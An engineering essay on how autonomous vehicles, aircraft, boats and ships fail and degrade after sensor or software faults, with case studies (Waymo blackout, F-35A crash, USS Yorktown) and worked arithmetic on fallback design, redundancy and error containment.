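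For a single boat, idling after a rejected input is reasonable because a support vessel can tow it in within an hour or so. But boats with identical software can all go idle at once, so whether idling is safe depends partly on how many tow boats are available.

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes the June accident, in which a boat moved when it should have stayed passive. A support vessel was towing the boat, built by BlackSea, out to sea with its engine in neutral and its autonomy off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the autonomy software, made by L3Harris, came on. The software had a rule to keep 80 metres away from every other object. The boat sped off while still tied to the support vessel, whose captain had no way to take control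 of it. The support vessel capsized and threw the captain into the water, and another crew rescued him.

The 80-metre rule is a sensible safety limit in open water. If the tow line was shorter than that, the boat violated the rule from the moment the software started, and no command could have satisfied it until the line broke. A monitor that enforced the rule would have made the same mistake as the agent. The organisers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

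During another test in July, a boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

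A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. It isn't clear whether the July boat had stopped deliberately in response to a fault. In either case, a drifting boat can't move out of the way, so its safety depended on the other boat detecting it in time. At 15 metres per second, with the delay and braking assumed earlier, the other boat would have had to detect a low hull among waves from 105 metres away.

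### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals across the city went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's driverless taxis responded. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some taxis waited long enough to add to the congestion.

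Waymo's figure covers successful crossings. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing, reported almost 1,600 stoppages, many of them at intersections or in the way of emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood described fire trucks and city buses stuck behind the cars.

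The self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman was concerned by the scale of the disruption. Autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they cannot determine how to proceed (Fortune, 2025). This usually works because a single waiting car delays only a few others until a remote worker replies, but the outage caused many cars to stop at the same time.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 40 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and so handle 80 a minute between them. At 20 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait almost four minutes. The waiting cars also slow the traffic, which makes it harder for everyone to clear the junctions. Waymo told the hearing that the actual surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders,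 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards it said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", improve its emergency procedures, and update its training for first responders. It also said that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and that it was adjusting them to the current size of its fleet.

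Information about power cuts should help the car interpret a signal that appears dark. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 signal in 10,000 is off, and the car's cameras fail to detect a lit signal 1 time in 10,000. A signal that appears dark is then about equally likely to be off or to be a red or green light the car has missed, so asking a person is sensible. If a power cut has turned off a third of the signals, the odds that the signal really is off rise to about 5,000 to 1, and asking is mostly a waste of time. But the outage report can also be wrong or out of date. A car that still relied on it after the power had returned would be too likely to treat a red light it had missed as a signal that was off.

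The change deals with power cuts but not other events that confuse many cars at once. When a storm flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026, several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended the service again, as CBS News also reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

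### Choosing where to stop

In run-time assurance terms, the problem is the condition that ends the backup's manoeuvre. If that condition is only "stationary", a car stopped in the middle of a junction meets it. If it is "stationary at the kerb, clear of junctions and fire stations", the recoverable set shrinks. A car may then enter a junction only if it is certain to get out on the other side, so it has to send its query well before the stop line and keep a route to the kerb open while it waits for the reply.

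Zheng and colleagues call this kind of planning proactive. The car follows one path as long as that path suits every likely outcome, and commits only when it has to. A car that reacts only when the reply fails to come may already be in the junction and have no good response left.

Reaching a safer stopping place requires more of the machine to be working. A car can stop in its lane with little more than brakes, but to park at the kerb it also needs steering, a view of the road and a free space. If it has lost its cameras, it may have to stop where it is, with its hazard lights on. The Navy's boats could have held their positions under power instead of drifting, but only with an engine, a rudder and a position reading that the software would accept. Designers therefore need a ranked list of ways to stop, with the inputs each one requires, and the last option should need almost no information.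 For a boat in shallow water, that could be dropping a mechanically released anchor.

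## Carrying on with reduced information or capability

An agent should carry on when it can't reach a safe place to stop, or when its remaining inputs are good enough to finish the job. The invented aircraft can keep flying in four ways if probe A fails.

| Way to continue | On the invented aircraft | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use a spare sensor | Probe B replaces probe A | Protection against another probe fault |
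| Estimate the missing value | Software works out airspeed from pitch and engine power | Accuracy |
| Use a simpler control law | The autopilot holds level flight and cruise power, ignoring airspeed | Precise control of speed |
| Permit fewer actions | The autopilot makes only gentle turns | Agility |

Designers often combine these. If software replaces the probes with an estimate, the extra error determines how far the permitted actions have to shrink. In the earlier fusion example, a healthy probe had an error of 0.5 metres per second (one standard deviation) and the pitch-and-power estimate an error of 3. Allowing for three standard deviations, an aircraft that shows 30 metres per second is really flying at 28.5 or more with the probe, but perhaps at only 21 with the estimate. A level turn at a bank angle φ raises the stall speed from 18 to 18/√(cos φ), so the steepest safe turn at a true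 speed v satisfies

cos φ = (18/v)²

That gives 66 degrees of bank with the probe and 42 degrees with the estimate.

### What engineers need to know about the fault

Engineers can call switching from probe A to probe B fail-operational only if they have evidence that the fault is in A, that its cause hasn't also affected B, that B is accurate enough for every manoeuvre, and that switching doesn't upset the aircraft.

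In fail-degraded operation, the software doesn't have to identify the fault exactly if it has a trustworthy bound on the error in the remaining information and a set of actions that is safe anywhere within that bound. However, other systems may have to adapt. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. On the invented aircraft, the supervisor that picks waypoints has to stop requesting 60-degree turns.

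Any response designed for a particular fault depends on diagnosing that fault correctly. Zheng and colleagues make this point about inferring what another driver will do, and it applies equally to sensors. If the software rejects airspeed sensor B when sensor A is the one that has iced over, a fail-operational design will keep flying at full performance using a false airspeed. When the diagnosis is in doubt, the degraded limits are the better choice.

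Boeing is adding an estimate of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to its 737 MAX airliners, which returned to service after accidents in 2018 and 2019. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* describes a system that derives the angle from five aircraft parameters and constantly compares it with readings from the two physical sensors. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check whether the sensors' vanes behave as they should in each phase of flight. At take-off, for example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose lifts, then measure near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A jammed vane would fail at least one of those tests, which helps locate the fault.

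Boeing tested the new system during the certification flights it finished in July 2026, according to its *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). Starting three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, US law will ground any 737 MAX that lacks such a system or an equivalent (Federal Register, 2025).

### Hill Air Force Base, 2022

An F-35A fighter crashed in Utah on 19 October 2022 because its software switched between data sources too often. The pilot ejected about 200 feet above the ground and had minor injuries. The loss came to $166 million. The main account is the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023).

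The F-35A has a probe and a set of flush pressure ports on each side. Its air data software turns their readings into values such as airspeed and angle of attack. An onboard mathematical model of the aircraft then uses those values to predict how the aircraft will respond to each movement of its control surfaces.

The aircraft was the third of four to land, about 3,600 feet behind the one ahead. Local rules for that day's wind required 9,000 feet, to keep pilots out of the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead.

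| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:07:44 | The aircraft crosses disturbed air for two seconds, with no warning and no noticeable effect |
| 18:08:27 | It enters disturbed air again, and the pilot feels a slight rumble |
| 18:08:29 | A caution reports degraded air data |
| 18:08:30 | The aircraft leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full power to abort the landing |
| 18:08:33 | The aircraft banks sharply to the left |
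| 18:08:34 | It departs from controlled flight |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejects |

The caution came on because the software had excluded the left probe. Over the same three seconds, the software switched to a backup source each time the right probe's readings went outside their limits, and switched back each time they recovered. The right probe's readings triggered no warning.

An abrupt change of source can make the control surfaces jump. Suppose the primary source gives an angle of 10 degrees and the backup gives 6. Adding a correction of 4 to the backup keeps the value at 10 at first, and fading the correction brings it smoothly down to 6. The F-35A's software added such a correction, called a "sump", to the on-board model at every change of source. Each correction normally faded over four seconds, but this was designed for a single change. In the wake, new corrections were added before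 the old ones had faded, and they accumulated. The software's angle of attack ended up more than 40 degrees from the true one, so the control laws moved the surfaces incorrectly for the aircraft's actual condition.

Investigators reproduced the failure in a simulator by excluding the left probe and making the right one drop in and out. Every attempt ended in loss of control. The simulator can't reproduce wake turbulence, so this is good evidence that the switching alone was enough to cause the loss of control. The pilot had no apparent warning until the simulated aircraft was out of control, and the harder the pilot fought for control, the more violently the aircraft departed from controlled flight.

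The U.S. Air Force board found that the flight control system and the air data hardware and firmware all performed as designed. It also listed, as a factor in the accident, an automated system that created an unsafe situation. Both findings can be true because the system was designed to handle a single change of air data source, and the wake caused many.

The board named the pilot's spacing as a contributing factor but also judged the F-35's written guidance insufficient. That guidance set a minimum of 3,000 feet, which pilots were to increase when they expected wake turbulence, whereas the F-16's guidance set a minimum of 6,000 feet for those conditions.

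The Air Force considers a repeat very unlikely, according to Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023). The crash was the first known case in over 600,000 flight hours. But one event in 600,000 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in about 108,000 hours to one in 24 million (a 95% interval), and the rate also depends on how closely pilots follow each other in to land.

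### How fading corrections add up

An invented model shows the arithmetic. Suppose each change of source adds a correction of 1, which falls in a straight line to 0 over four seconds. After t seconds, 1 − t/4 of it remains. If seven changes occur half a second apart, the total just after the seventh is

1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 4.375

So the software is adding 4.375 times the correction its designers planned for. In this model, each correction would have to be about 9 degrees for the error to reach 40 degrees after seven changes.

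If the changes continue, the peak total levels off at (T/d + 1)/2, where T is the fading time and d is the time between changes.

| Time between changes | Largest total correction |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1 |
| 2 seconds | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 2.5 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.5 |
| 0.1 seconds | 20.5 |

The model assumes that every correction has the same sign. That would be false if both sources were steady, because switching from a reading of 10 to one of 6 would need a correction of +4, switching back would need −4, and the two would mostly cancel. But a probe in disturbed air isn't steady. If it drops out at 12 and returns at 8 while the backup stays at 6, the corrections are +6 and −2, and each such round trip leaves a net +4.

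### Dwell times, latches and caps

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which makes the software stay with a source for a set period after each change. In the model, a dwell time of four seconds keeps the total at 1. However, the software may then have to keep using a source that has just failed, and the invented aircraft can go from cruise to a stall in 1.2 seconds.

A better version lets the software leave a bad source at once but return to it only after four seconds of good readings. The total can then approach 2, because the software may leave the primary source again just after returning to it. In Utah, this rule would have kept the F-35A on its backup for the whole three-second disturbance. That might have saved the aircraft, but only if the backup was good enough to fly on alone, close to the ground.

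A stricter remedy is to latch the software on the backup, as in the boat example. Some of the automotive writers whom Stolte and colleagues review include latching in their definition of fail-safe. Latching allows only one correction per source, but a few seconds of rough air can then rule out a healthy probe for the rest of the flight. On the F-35A, latching would have ruled out both probes because of a wake that lasted three seconds.

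A compromise is to latch only after, say, three dropouts in ten seconds. This still allows five changes (out, back, out, back, out), and if they come quickly, the model's total approaches 5. A count therefore also needs a dwell time or a cap.

A cap limits the total correction directly. With a cap of 2 and changes half a second apart, the third change would take the total to 2.625, so the software leaves out 0.625 and the control surfaces jump by that much. A jump near the ground is unwelcome, but a pilot or a monitor can detect it, whereas the growing error in Utah stayed hidden. Reaching the cap is also a clear sign that the estimate is no longer reliable, so the software should then raise an alarm and switch to a control law that doesn't need air data.

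Designers can also avoid hard switches by blending two sources all the time. An older patent (Google Patents' *Method for developing air data for use in flight control systems*) describes this for angle of attack and sideslip. It notes that pressure measurements tend to be inaccurate in another aircraft's wake, so its method uses data from inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion, for fast changes and a calculation from aerodynamic forces for slow ones.

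Blending lets errors in slowly instead of all at once. If the slow source is wrong by E degrees for t seconds, and the blend has a time constant of τ seconds, the estimate goes wrong by

E(1 − e^(−t/τ))

With τ at 10 seconds, an error of 10 degrees lasting three seconds shifts the estimate by only 2.6 degrees. A longer time constant would reduce this shift, but a constant drift b in the fast source produces a lasting error of bτ. With τ at 10 seconds, a drift of 0.1 degrees per second causes a lasting error of 1 degree.

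*Flight Testing Air Data Sensor Failure Handling with Hybrid Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* applies a similar blend to the control law itself. According to the paper, losing air data usually triggers a backup mode that relies on inertial sensors alone and gives pilots less help when they are already under stress. The hybrid law combines two methods of calculating control movements, and it kept the aircraft's handling more or less the same after a partial or complete loss of air data.

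A controller can also be made to respond to uncertainty in its estimate. Many flight controllers treat an estimate as the truth, so they try to correct errors that exist only in the software. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026) proposes a way to stop the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft from treating uncertainty as a real deviation from course during brief sensor outages. This would help only if the software recognised the uncertainty. In Utah, that would have required an error bound that grew each time the estimate's source changed.

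A learned controller in the F-35A would have received the same false angle. Smoothing also makes such an error harder to detect, because it removes the jump that a rate-of-change check relies on. In a network with memory, traces of bad readings can persist in the internal state, and no engineer has set how quickly they fade. Training with sensors that are missing for a whole episode, as on the fusion machine DIII-D, doesn't cover this case. Training needs to include sensors that drop out and return several times within a few seconds.

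### Learned replacements for lost sensors

Recent work on underwater vehicles tests whether a network can replace a sensor entirely. These vehicles can't receive satellite navigation signals under water, so many carry a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed to measure speed. The log stops working when the seabed is too soft or too far away. The vehicle must then rely on its inertial sensors, whose small errors grow quickly.

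In *Transformer-Based Robust Underwater Inertial Navigation in Prolonged Doppler Velocity Log Outages*, Yampolsky, Cohen and Klein (2025) trained a network to predict the missing velocity from the last three velocity readings and four seconds of inertial data. They recorded 13 missions in the Mediterranean, kept two for testing, and deleted up to 50 seconds of velocity readings at five random points in each. The table gives the average velocity error in metres per second.

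| Test mission | Length of outage | Inertial sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12 | 30 seconds | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| M12 | 50 seconds | 4.57 | 1.13 |
| M13 | 30 seconds | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| M13 | 50 seconds | 2.25 | 1.03 |

The network made a large difference during the long outages but little during the short outage on M13. This is encouraging because the training examples had only one missing reading in four, whereas the longest test outage removed about 50 in a row. However, the navigation filter treats each prediction as though the sensor had never failed. Yampolsky and colleagues chose this deliberately, but it discards the distinction between measured and predicted values, so downstream components cannot widen their safety margins during an outage.

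Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, removed the velocity log from the calculation for entire missions. Three small networks, each with fewer than 500 parameters, estimated the vehicle's speed from its motion, depth, thruster commands, battery voltage and current. Over three test missions, the estimated position drifted by an average of 93 metres per hour with the networks and 104 with the velocity log.

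Networks trained to reproduce a sensor's readings would not be expected to outperform it, and three missions of 6 to 10 minutes are too few to establish that they do. The networks did better than the sensor on the two missions with strong currents but worse on the calmest, where their drift was 65 metres per hour against the sensor's 40. Zhou and colleagues suggest that voltage and electrical current data helped because they reflected the thrusters' actual force, but want more data to confirm this. Both experiments replayed recorded missions, so a bad estimate could not change the vehicle's course.

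A learned replacement also depends on the machine staying as it was during training. If an operator removes the velocity log to save money, Zhou and colleagues recommend fitting a dummy of the same shape and underwater weight, because the vehicle would otherwise move differently. A damaged fin or a heavier payload could cause the same problem without anyone noticing.

It helps if the replacement uses different physics from the lost sensor. *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (2026) uses a network to infer angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's structure at Mach 5 and Mach 8. This method needs no opening that could become blocked. The network's estimates seem most reliable when conditions resemble the training data.

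An agent can cope without a sensor more easily when it doesn't have to identify the fault itself. *Sequential estimation of disturbed aerodynamic flows from sparse measurements* (2025) reports that a learned estimator of airflow lost little accuracy when one of its most informative pressure sensors failed. The researchers simulated the failure by raising that sensor's stated variance by a factor of 1,000, so the filter nearly ignored it. This shows that the other sensors held enough information, but a real sensor that failed while its stated variance stayed the same would do more harm.

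### Learned control after a fault

The same diagnosis problem arises when an actuator fails. The classical method identifies the fault and switches to a controller designed for it. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) calls this brittle, because each fault needs its own signature and there are quickly too many combinations for a table of responses to cover. For example, if each of eight thrusters can be healthy, weak, stuck or dead, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations.

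Some learned controllers can handle many faults but still need a diagnosis of which one has occurred. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller receives six numbers that encode whether each aileron and the rudder is stuck and at what angle. The paper assumes that another module supplies these numbers, for instance by comparing commanded and measured positions. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, describes FaultNet, in which one network diagnoses a loss of actuator strength or a constant offset and passes the result to a learned controller. A wrong diagnosis would make such a controller compensate for a fault that doesn't exist.

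Other controllers receive no diagnosis and have to adapt to the machine's behaviour. The work on thrusters trains two networks together, an "actor" that picks the commands and a "critic" that predicts how well they will work. During training, only the critic receives the thrusters' true condition. The vehicle doesn't need the critic after training, so it can operate without fault sensors. The experiments indicate that giving the critic this information is the main reason the actor learns to tolerate faults.

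*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) leaves the trained controller unchanged and adds corrections while the machine runs, using recordings of fault-free movement as a reference. Its tests on simulated robots used faults that lasted for the whole run, such as weakened actuators and extra friction. Lasting faults give a controller time to adapt, but an intermittent fault can disappear just as the correction takes effect. The correction then acts on a healthy machine, much as the leftover corrections did in Utah.

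For now, some of the strongest evidence from real machines comes from a conventional design. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a four-rotor aircraft that detects and diagnoses a rotor failure in flight. Losing a rotor makes the aircraft spin rapidly, so they added plates that resist the spin and a planner that uses the diagnosis to choose suitable paths. After losing a rotor, the aircraft kept flying through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forest. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies learning to a similar failure and notes that there has been little research on learned control after such failures.

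### Why differently trained models err together

Engineers can train a second network on different data, or with a different structure, to serve as a backup. The protection it adds depends on how often both networks are wrong at once.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much voting improves the reliability of ordinary programs written by AI. Coding agents wrote 48 versions of a missile-interception program, using different agents, models and programming languages, and each version was run on a million test inputs. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three versions failed on 131, so voting cut failures by a factor of about three. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 800, to about 0.45 in a million (3 × 0.000387²). Many of the shared failures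 came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to interpret.

Different object-detection networks also fail on some of the same objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tested several detectors on images from a driving simulator. A single detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. Two different detectors were both wrong on 9.6%, and five were all wrong on 4.4%, errors that no vote among them could correct. Combining similar designs helped least. Two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on 15.1% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of different designs.

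One detector with five cameras left 9.7% of errors common to all five views. Five detectors on one camera therefore seem better than one detector on five cameras, but every camera in the test was working. If the single camera froze, all five detectors would receive the same old image.

Language models show the pattern even more strongly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agreed more often when both were wrong if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. Replacing both models in a pair with better ones may therefore reduce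 the number of errors but increase the share that both models make.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) counts different models as a single fault domain if they read the same faulty telemetry or use the same tools, meaning that one fault can mislead all of them.

Engineers who add a spare network should test the pair on recordings with realistic faults and count how often both are wrong in the same way. Suppose each network is badly wrong on 1% of the recordings, and both are wrong in the same way on 0.4%. Comparing their outputs then catches only 60% of the dangerous errors, and an estimate from a different kind of sensor would probably help more than a third network.

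## Keeping one component's error from spreading

A spare sensor or a second network helps only if the fault that disabled the original doesn't reach it too. On 21 September 1997, an error from a single bad database entry spread to all the control terminals on the cruiser USS Yorktown's network and left the ship without propulsion.

### USS Yorktown, 1997

The Yorktown was the US Navy's test ship for Smart Ship, a programme that used networked PCs to run a warship with a smaller crew. The PCs ran Microsoft's Windows NT. The Standard Monitoring and Control System (SMCS), made by Canadian Aviation Electronics (CAE), ran the propulsion, fuel and electrical machinery through 27 remote terminals.

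Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* reports that a fuel valve was shut but SMCS didn't show it as shut. A petty officer tried to calibrate the valve by hand and entered a zero in the ship's database. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* cites a memo written a month later by Vice Admiral Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface force. He wrote that the computers couldn't divide by the zero, the database overflowed, and all the consoles and remote terminals on the network crashed. Fleet officials said the ship was without propulsion for about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

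It isn't clear how the division led to the crash. Navy officials variously described a database overflow, a database overload and a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Dividing by zero doesn't normally cause any of these, so at least one step is missing from the accounts.

CAE said it responded to the ship's call for help within two hours, with a workaround that let the crew reboot the whole control system. The crew later learned that they only had to "change the zero to any number" to bring everything back. This suggests that the zero stayed in the database throughout the outage, and that a terminal restarted without that change would have failed again.

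### What the Navy and its critics disputed

Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced control systems for the Atlantic Fleet, described a more serious failure, saying the Yorktown needed a tow into Norfolk and two days of repairs at the pier. Fleet officials denied the tow and said the failure was briefer than he claimed. The ship's commanding officer, Eric Sweigard, said it reached Norfolk under its own power. His predecessor, Richard Rushton, said in Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* that the ship used emergency power.

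The two durations are compatible if one is the time spent on repairs and the other is the time without propulsion. Whether the ship was towed is harder to settle. Sweigard was better placed to know than DiGiorgio, but the Navy had an interest in defending its programme, and one of its own officials, Ron Redman, said that system failures had led to several tows. Rushton denied that the ship had ever needed a tow.

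They also disagreed about the cause:

- DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT, and Redman said that NT had caused other shutdowns aboard.
- Navy officials blamed human error, although the deputy chief information officer leading an inquiry saw "a basic programming problem".
- CAE blamed an obsolete version of SMCS. In Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash*, the company said that it had fitted the system in eight months instead of the usual three years or so, and that the ship went to sea without formal testing and software certification.

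Rushton confirmed the Navy had deliberately left out the usual safeguards on data fields during development. He also said buffer overflows had cut the ship's propulsion twice before, between July 1995 and June 1997. *Smart ship* (Rhea, 1998) cites him on two power losses of about 30 minutes each. These are probably the same events, although the article places them in September 1997.

The repair is the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. If changing one number restored everything on the same PCs and operating system, Windows NT by itself can't have caused the failure. It may have made matters worse by letting one program's failure bring down a whole PC, but that alone wouldn't explain why 27 terminals failed. DiGiorgio's other remark is more helpful: "There is very little segregation of error when software shares bad data." Human error explains the least, because the petty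 officer was trying to correct a faulty display with a tool the system provided, and on any ship someone will eventually type a wrong number.

The error had to pass through a series of steps, and a barrier at any of them could have stopped it or reduced the damage.

| Step | Possible barrier |
|---|---|
| SMCS fails to show that a valve is shut | A comparison of the displayed position with the fuel flow |
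| A sailor edits calibration data at sea | A lock on maintenance functions while the ship is under way |
| The zero enters the database | A range check on the field |
| A program divides by the zero | A test of the divisor that rejects the new entry and keeps the old one |
| The database program fails | Isolation of that program from the rest of the system |
| The consoles and terminals fail | A local copy, in each terminal, of the last settings that worked |
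| The ship loses propulsion | Engine controls that work without the network |
| The terminals restart and read the zero again | An automatic return to earlier settings |

CAE said its normal products don't include the maintenance terminal the crew used, so the second barrier existed on other ships. The early barriers are cheap but catch only certain errors. A range check would have stopped the zero, but not a calibration that was wrong by 20%. Engine controls that work without the network cost more, but would also help after a fire or a cut cable. The Yorktown had two emergency power units, which may be why it could still move without its main engines.

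Official assessments had not eliminated these weaknesses. A Navy operational assessment in March 1997 found no major deficiencies and recommended the system for other ships. The fleet approved the final Smart Ship report on 17 October, less than four weeks after the crash, but the report did not mention it.

### Containment regions

A containment region is a part of a system whose errors stop at its boundary. On the Yorktown, the whole control network was in effect one region.

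Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that each function in older airliners, such as the autopilot or flight management, had its own computer system, partly by historical accident. The functions exchanged data but shared little else, so a fault in one had few ways to reach another. This arrangement takes as many as 50 processors for the major functions of a large airliner. Newer designs run several functions on one shared computer, where a faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to its actuators. Rushby considers it almost impossible for a function to protect itself against this, so the shared computer has to keep the functions apart, which is called partitioning.

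Suppose the invented aircraft's learned controller and its conventional autopilot share a computer. They need three kinds of separation:

- **Memory.** The hardware lets each program write only to its own area, so a fault in the controller can't change the stall speed stored in the autopilot.
- **Time.** Each program gets a fixed share of every cycle, and the computer interrupts any program that exceeds its share.
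- **Communication.** Each program can send only certain messages, to certain receivers, at a limited rate. The controller can send throttle requests to the autopilot but can't address the motor directly.

Separation in time matters most for agents whose computing time varies, such as a planner that searches longer in a cluttered scene. Suppose the autopilot needs 20 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle, and the agent, which runs first, usually takes 50. If the agent takes 90, the total is 110 and the autopilot's command is late. A 70-millisecond limit would stop the agent before it finished, and the autopilot would still finish on time.

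Partitioning doesn't protect against a failure of the shared computer itself. Protecting against that requires a copy of the function on another machine. Partitioning also depends on the software that enforces it. Rushby compares partitions on a complete operating system with partitions on a minimal kernel, the small core that controls access to the hardware. With a kernel, much less software has to be correct. He mentions proposals to run flight functions on mass-market systems such as Windows NT, and thinks scepticism about them is reasonable.

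Even perfect partitioning might not have prevented the Yorktown failure, because the zero could spread without unauthorized access to another component's memory. If the terminals read it as ordinary data, it crossed every boundary by a permitted route. Partitioning controls which components may send messages and when, so input checks at the boundary are still needed to reject unacceptable content.

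Separation can also cause problems. Rushby describes aircraft in which one computer controls engine thrust and another controls pitch, although thrust and pitch each affect both speed and height. In turbulence, each computer's corrections can keep disrupting the other's. Functions that control closely linked quantities may therefore need to share a region, and a fault in that region can then affect all of them.

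### Losing a service without losing everything that uses it

A terminal that needs a central database at every moment can't be more reliable than the database. Suppose propulsion needs 27 terminals, a network and a database all working at once, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, propulsion is available 97.1% of the time (0.999²⁹), so it is unavailable for about ten days a year.

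The terminals could instead keep a copy of the last settings that worked and run on it while the database is down, since a valve's calibration, unlike an airspeed, may stay correct for months. But if every change goes to all 27 terminals at once, a bad entry in the database would corrupt all 27 copies. Sending each change to one terminal first, and to the others only after that one has run normally, would limit the loss to one terminal.

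Redundant routes don't solve this problem. According to Rhea, the design planned for the Yorktown's sister ships had redundant logic and five data paths through the hull in case of fire or explosion. All five paths would deliver the same zero. The design also let any workstation monitor and control every function, which is convenient after battle damage but allows a software fault in one workstation to affect them all. *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'* (Walsh, 2001) reports that the Navy later reduced the design and chose to keep an old copper data loop in place of at least one new fibre network. Containment was only one reason, and perhaps not the main one. The first installation had taken 70 weeks instead of nine, and Navy officials said the ships didn't need so much capability.

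### Measuring how easily errors pass through

Few projects can afford a barrier at every step. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, provide a way to choose between locations. They define the error permeability of a module, for a given input and output, as

P = Pr(error in the output | error in the input)

The chance that an error travels along a whole path is the product of the permeabilities on it. For three modules with permeabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, this is

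0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

A barrier that stops 95% of errors lets 5% through, and reduces the figure to 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018.

Hiller and colleagues measured permeability in the software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways. The aircraft catches a cable wound on two drums, and the software counts a drum's rotation and sets the braking pressure. In each run, the researchers flipped one of an input signal's 16 bits at one of 10 moments, with one of 25 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. They compared the resulting 4,000 runs per input with fault-free runs. The table shows the results along an error's path from the rotation sensor to the brake valve.

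| Step | Permeability |
|---|---|
| Sensor pulses to running count | 0.480 |
| Running count to target pressure | 0.477 |
| Target pressure to valve command | 0.884 |
| Valve command to the register that sets the valve | 0.860 |
| Whole path | 0.174 |

An error in the same sensor can also take three other paths, with products of 0.132, 0.053 and 0.002. The paths share some steps, so their probabilities don't add. If the products are right, the chance that the error reaches the valve by at least one path is no less than the largest of the four products, 17%, and no more than their sum, 36%.

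Moving a barrier from one step to another doesn't change the product on a single path, but in a branching system its position matters a great deal. All 13 paths with a product above zero passed through the target pressure and the valve command, so a barrier at either point would cover all of them. Even a good check on the measured pressure would have been of little use, because errors from the pressure sensor never reached that value in the tests (0.000), although errors in that value easily reached the valve command (0.920).

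### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying is correct only if each module responds to errors from the module before it as it did to the errors in the tests. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri's *EPIC*, a later and fuller version of the method, lists several situations that its figures don't cover.

One limitation is that the tests corrupted one input at a time, but several may be wrong together. With three airspeed probes and mid-value selection, a gross error in one probe hardly affects the output, so that probe's permeability is close to zero. If two probes ice up and give the same wrong reading, the output is wrong every time.

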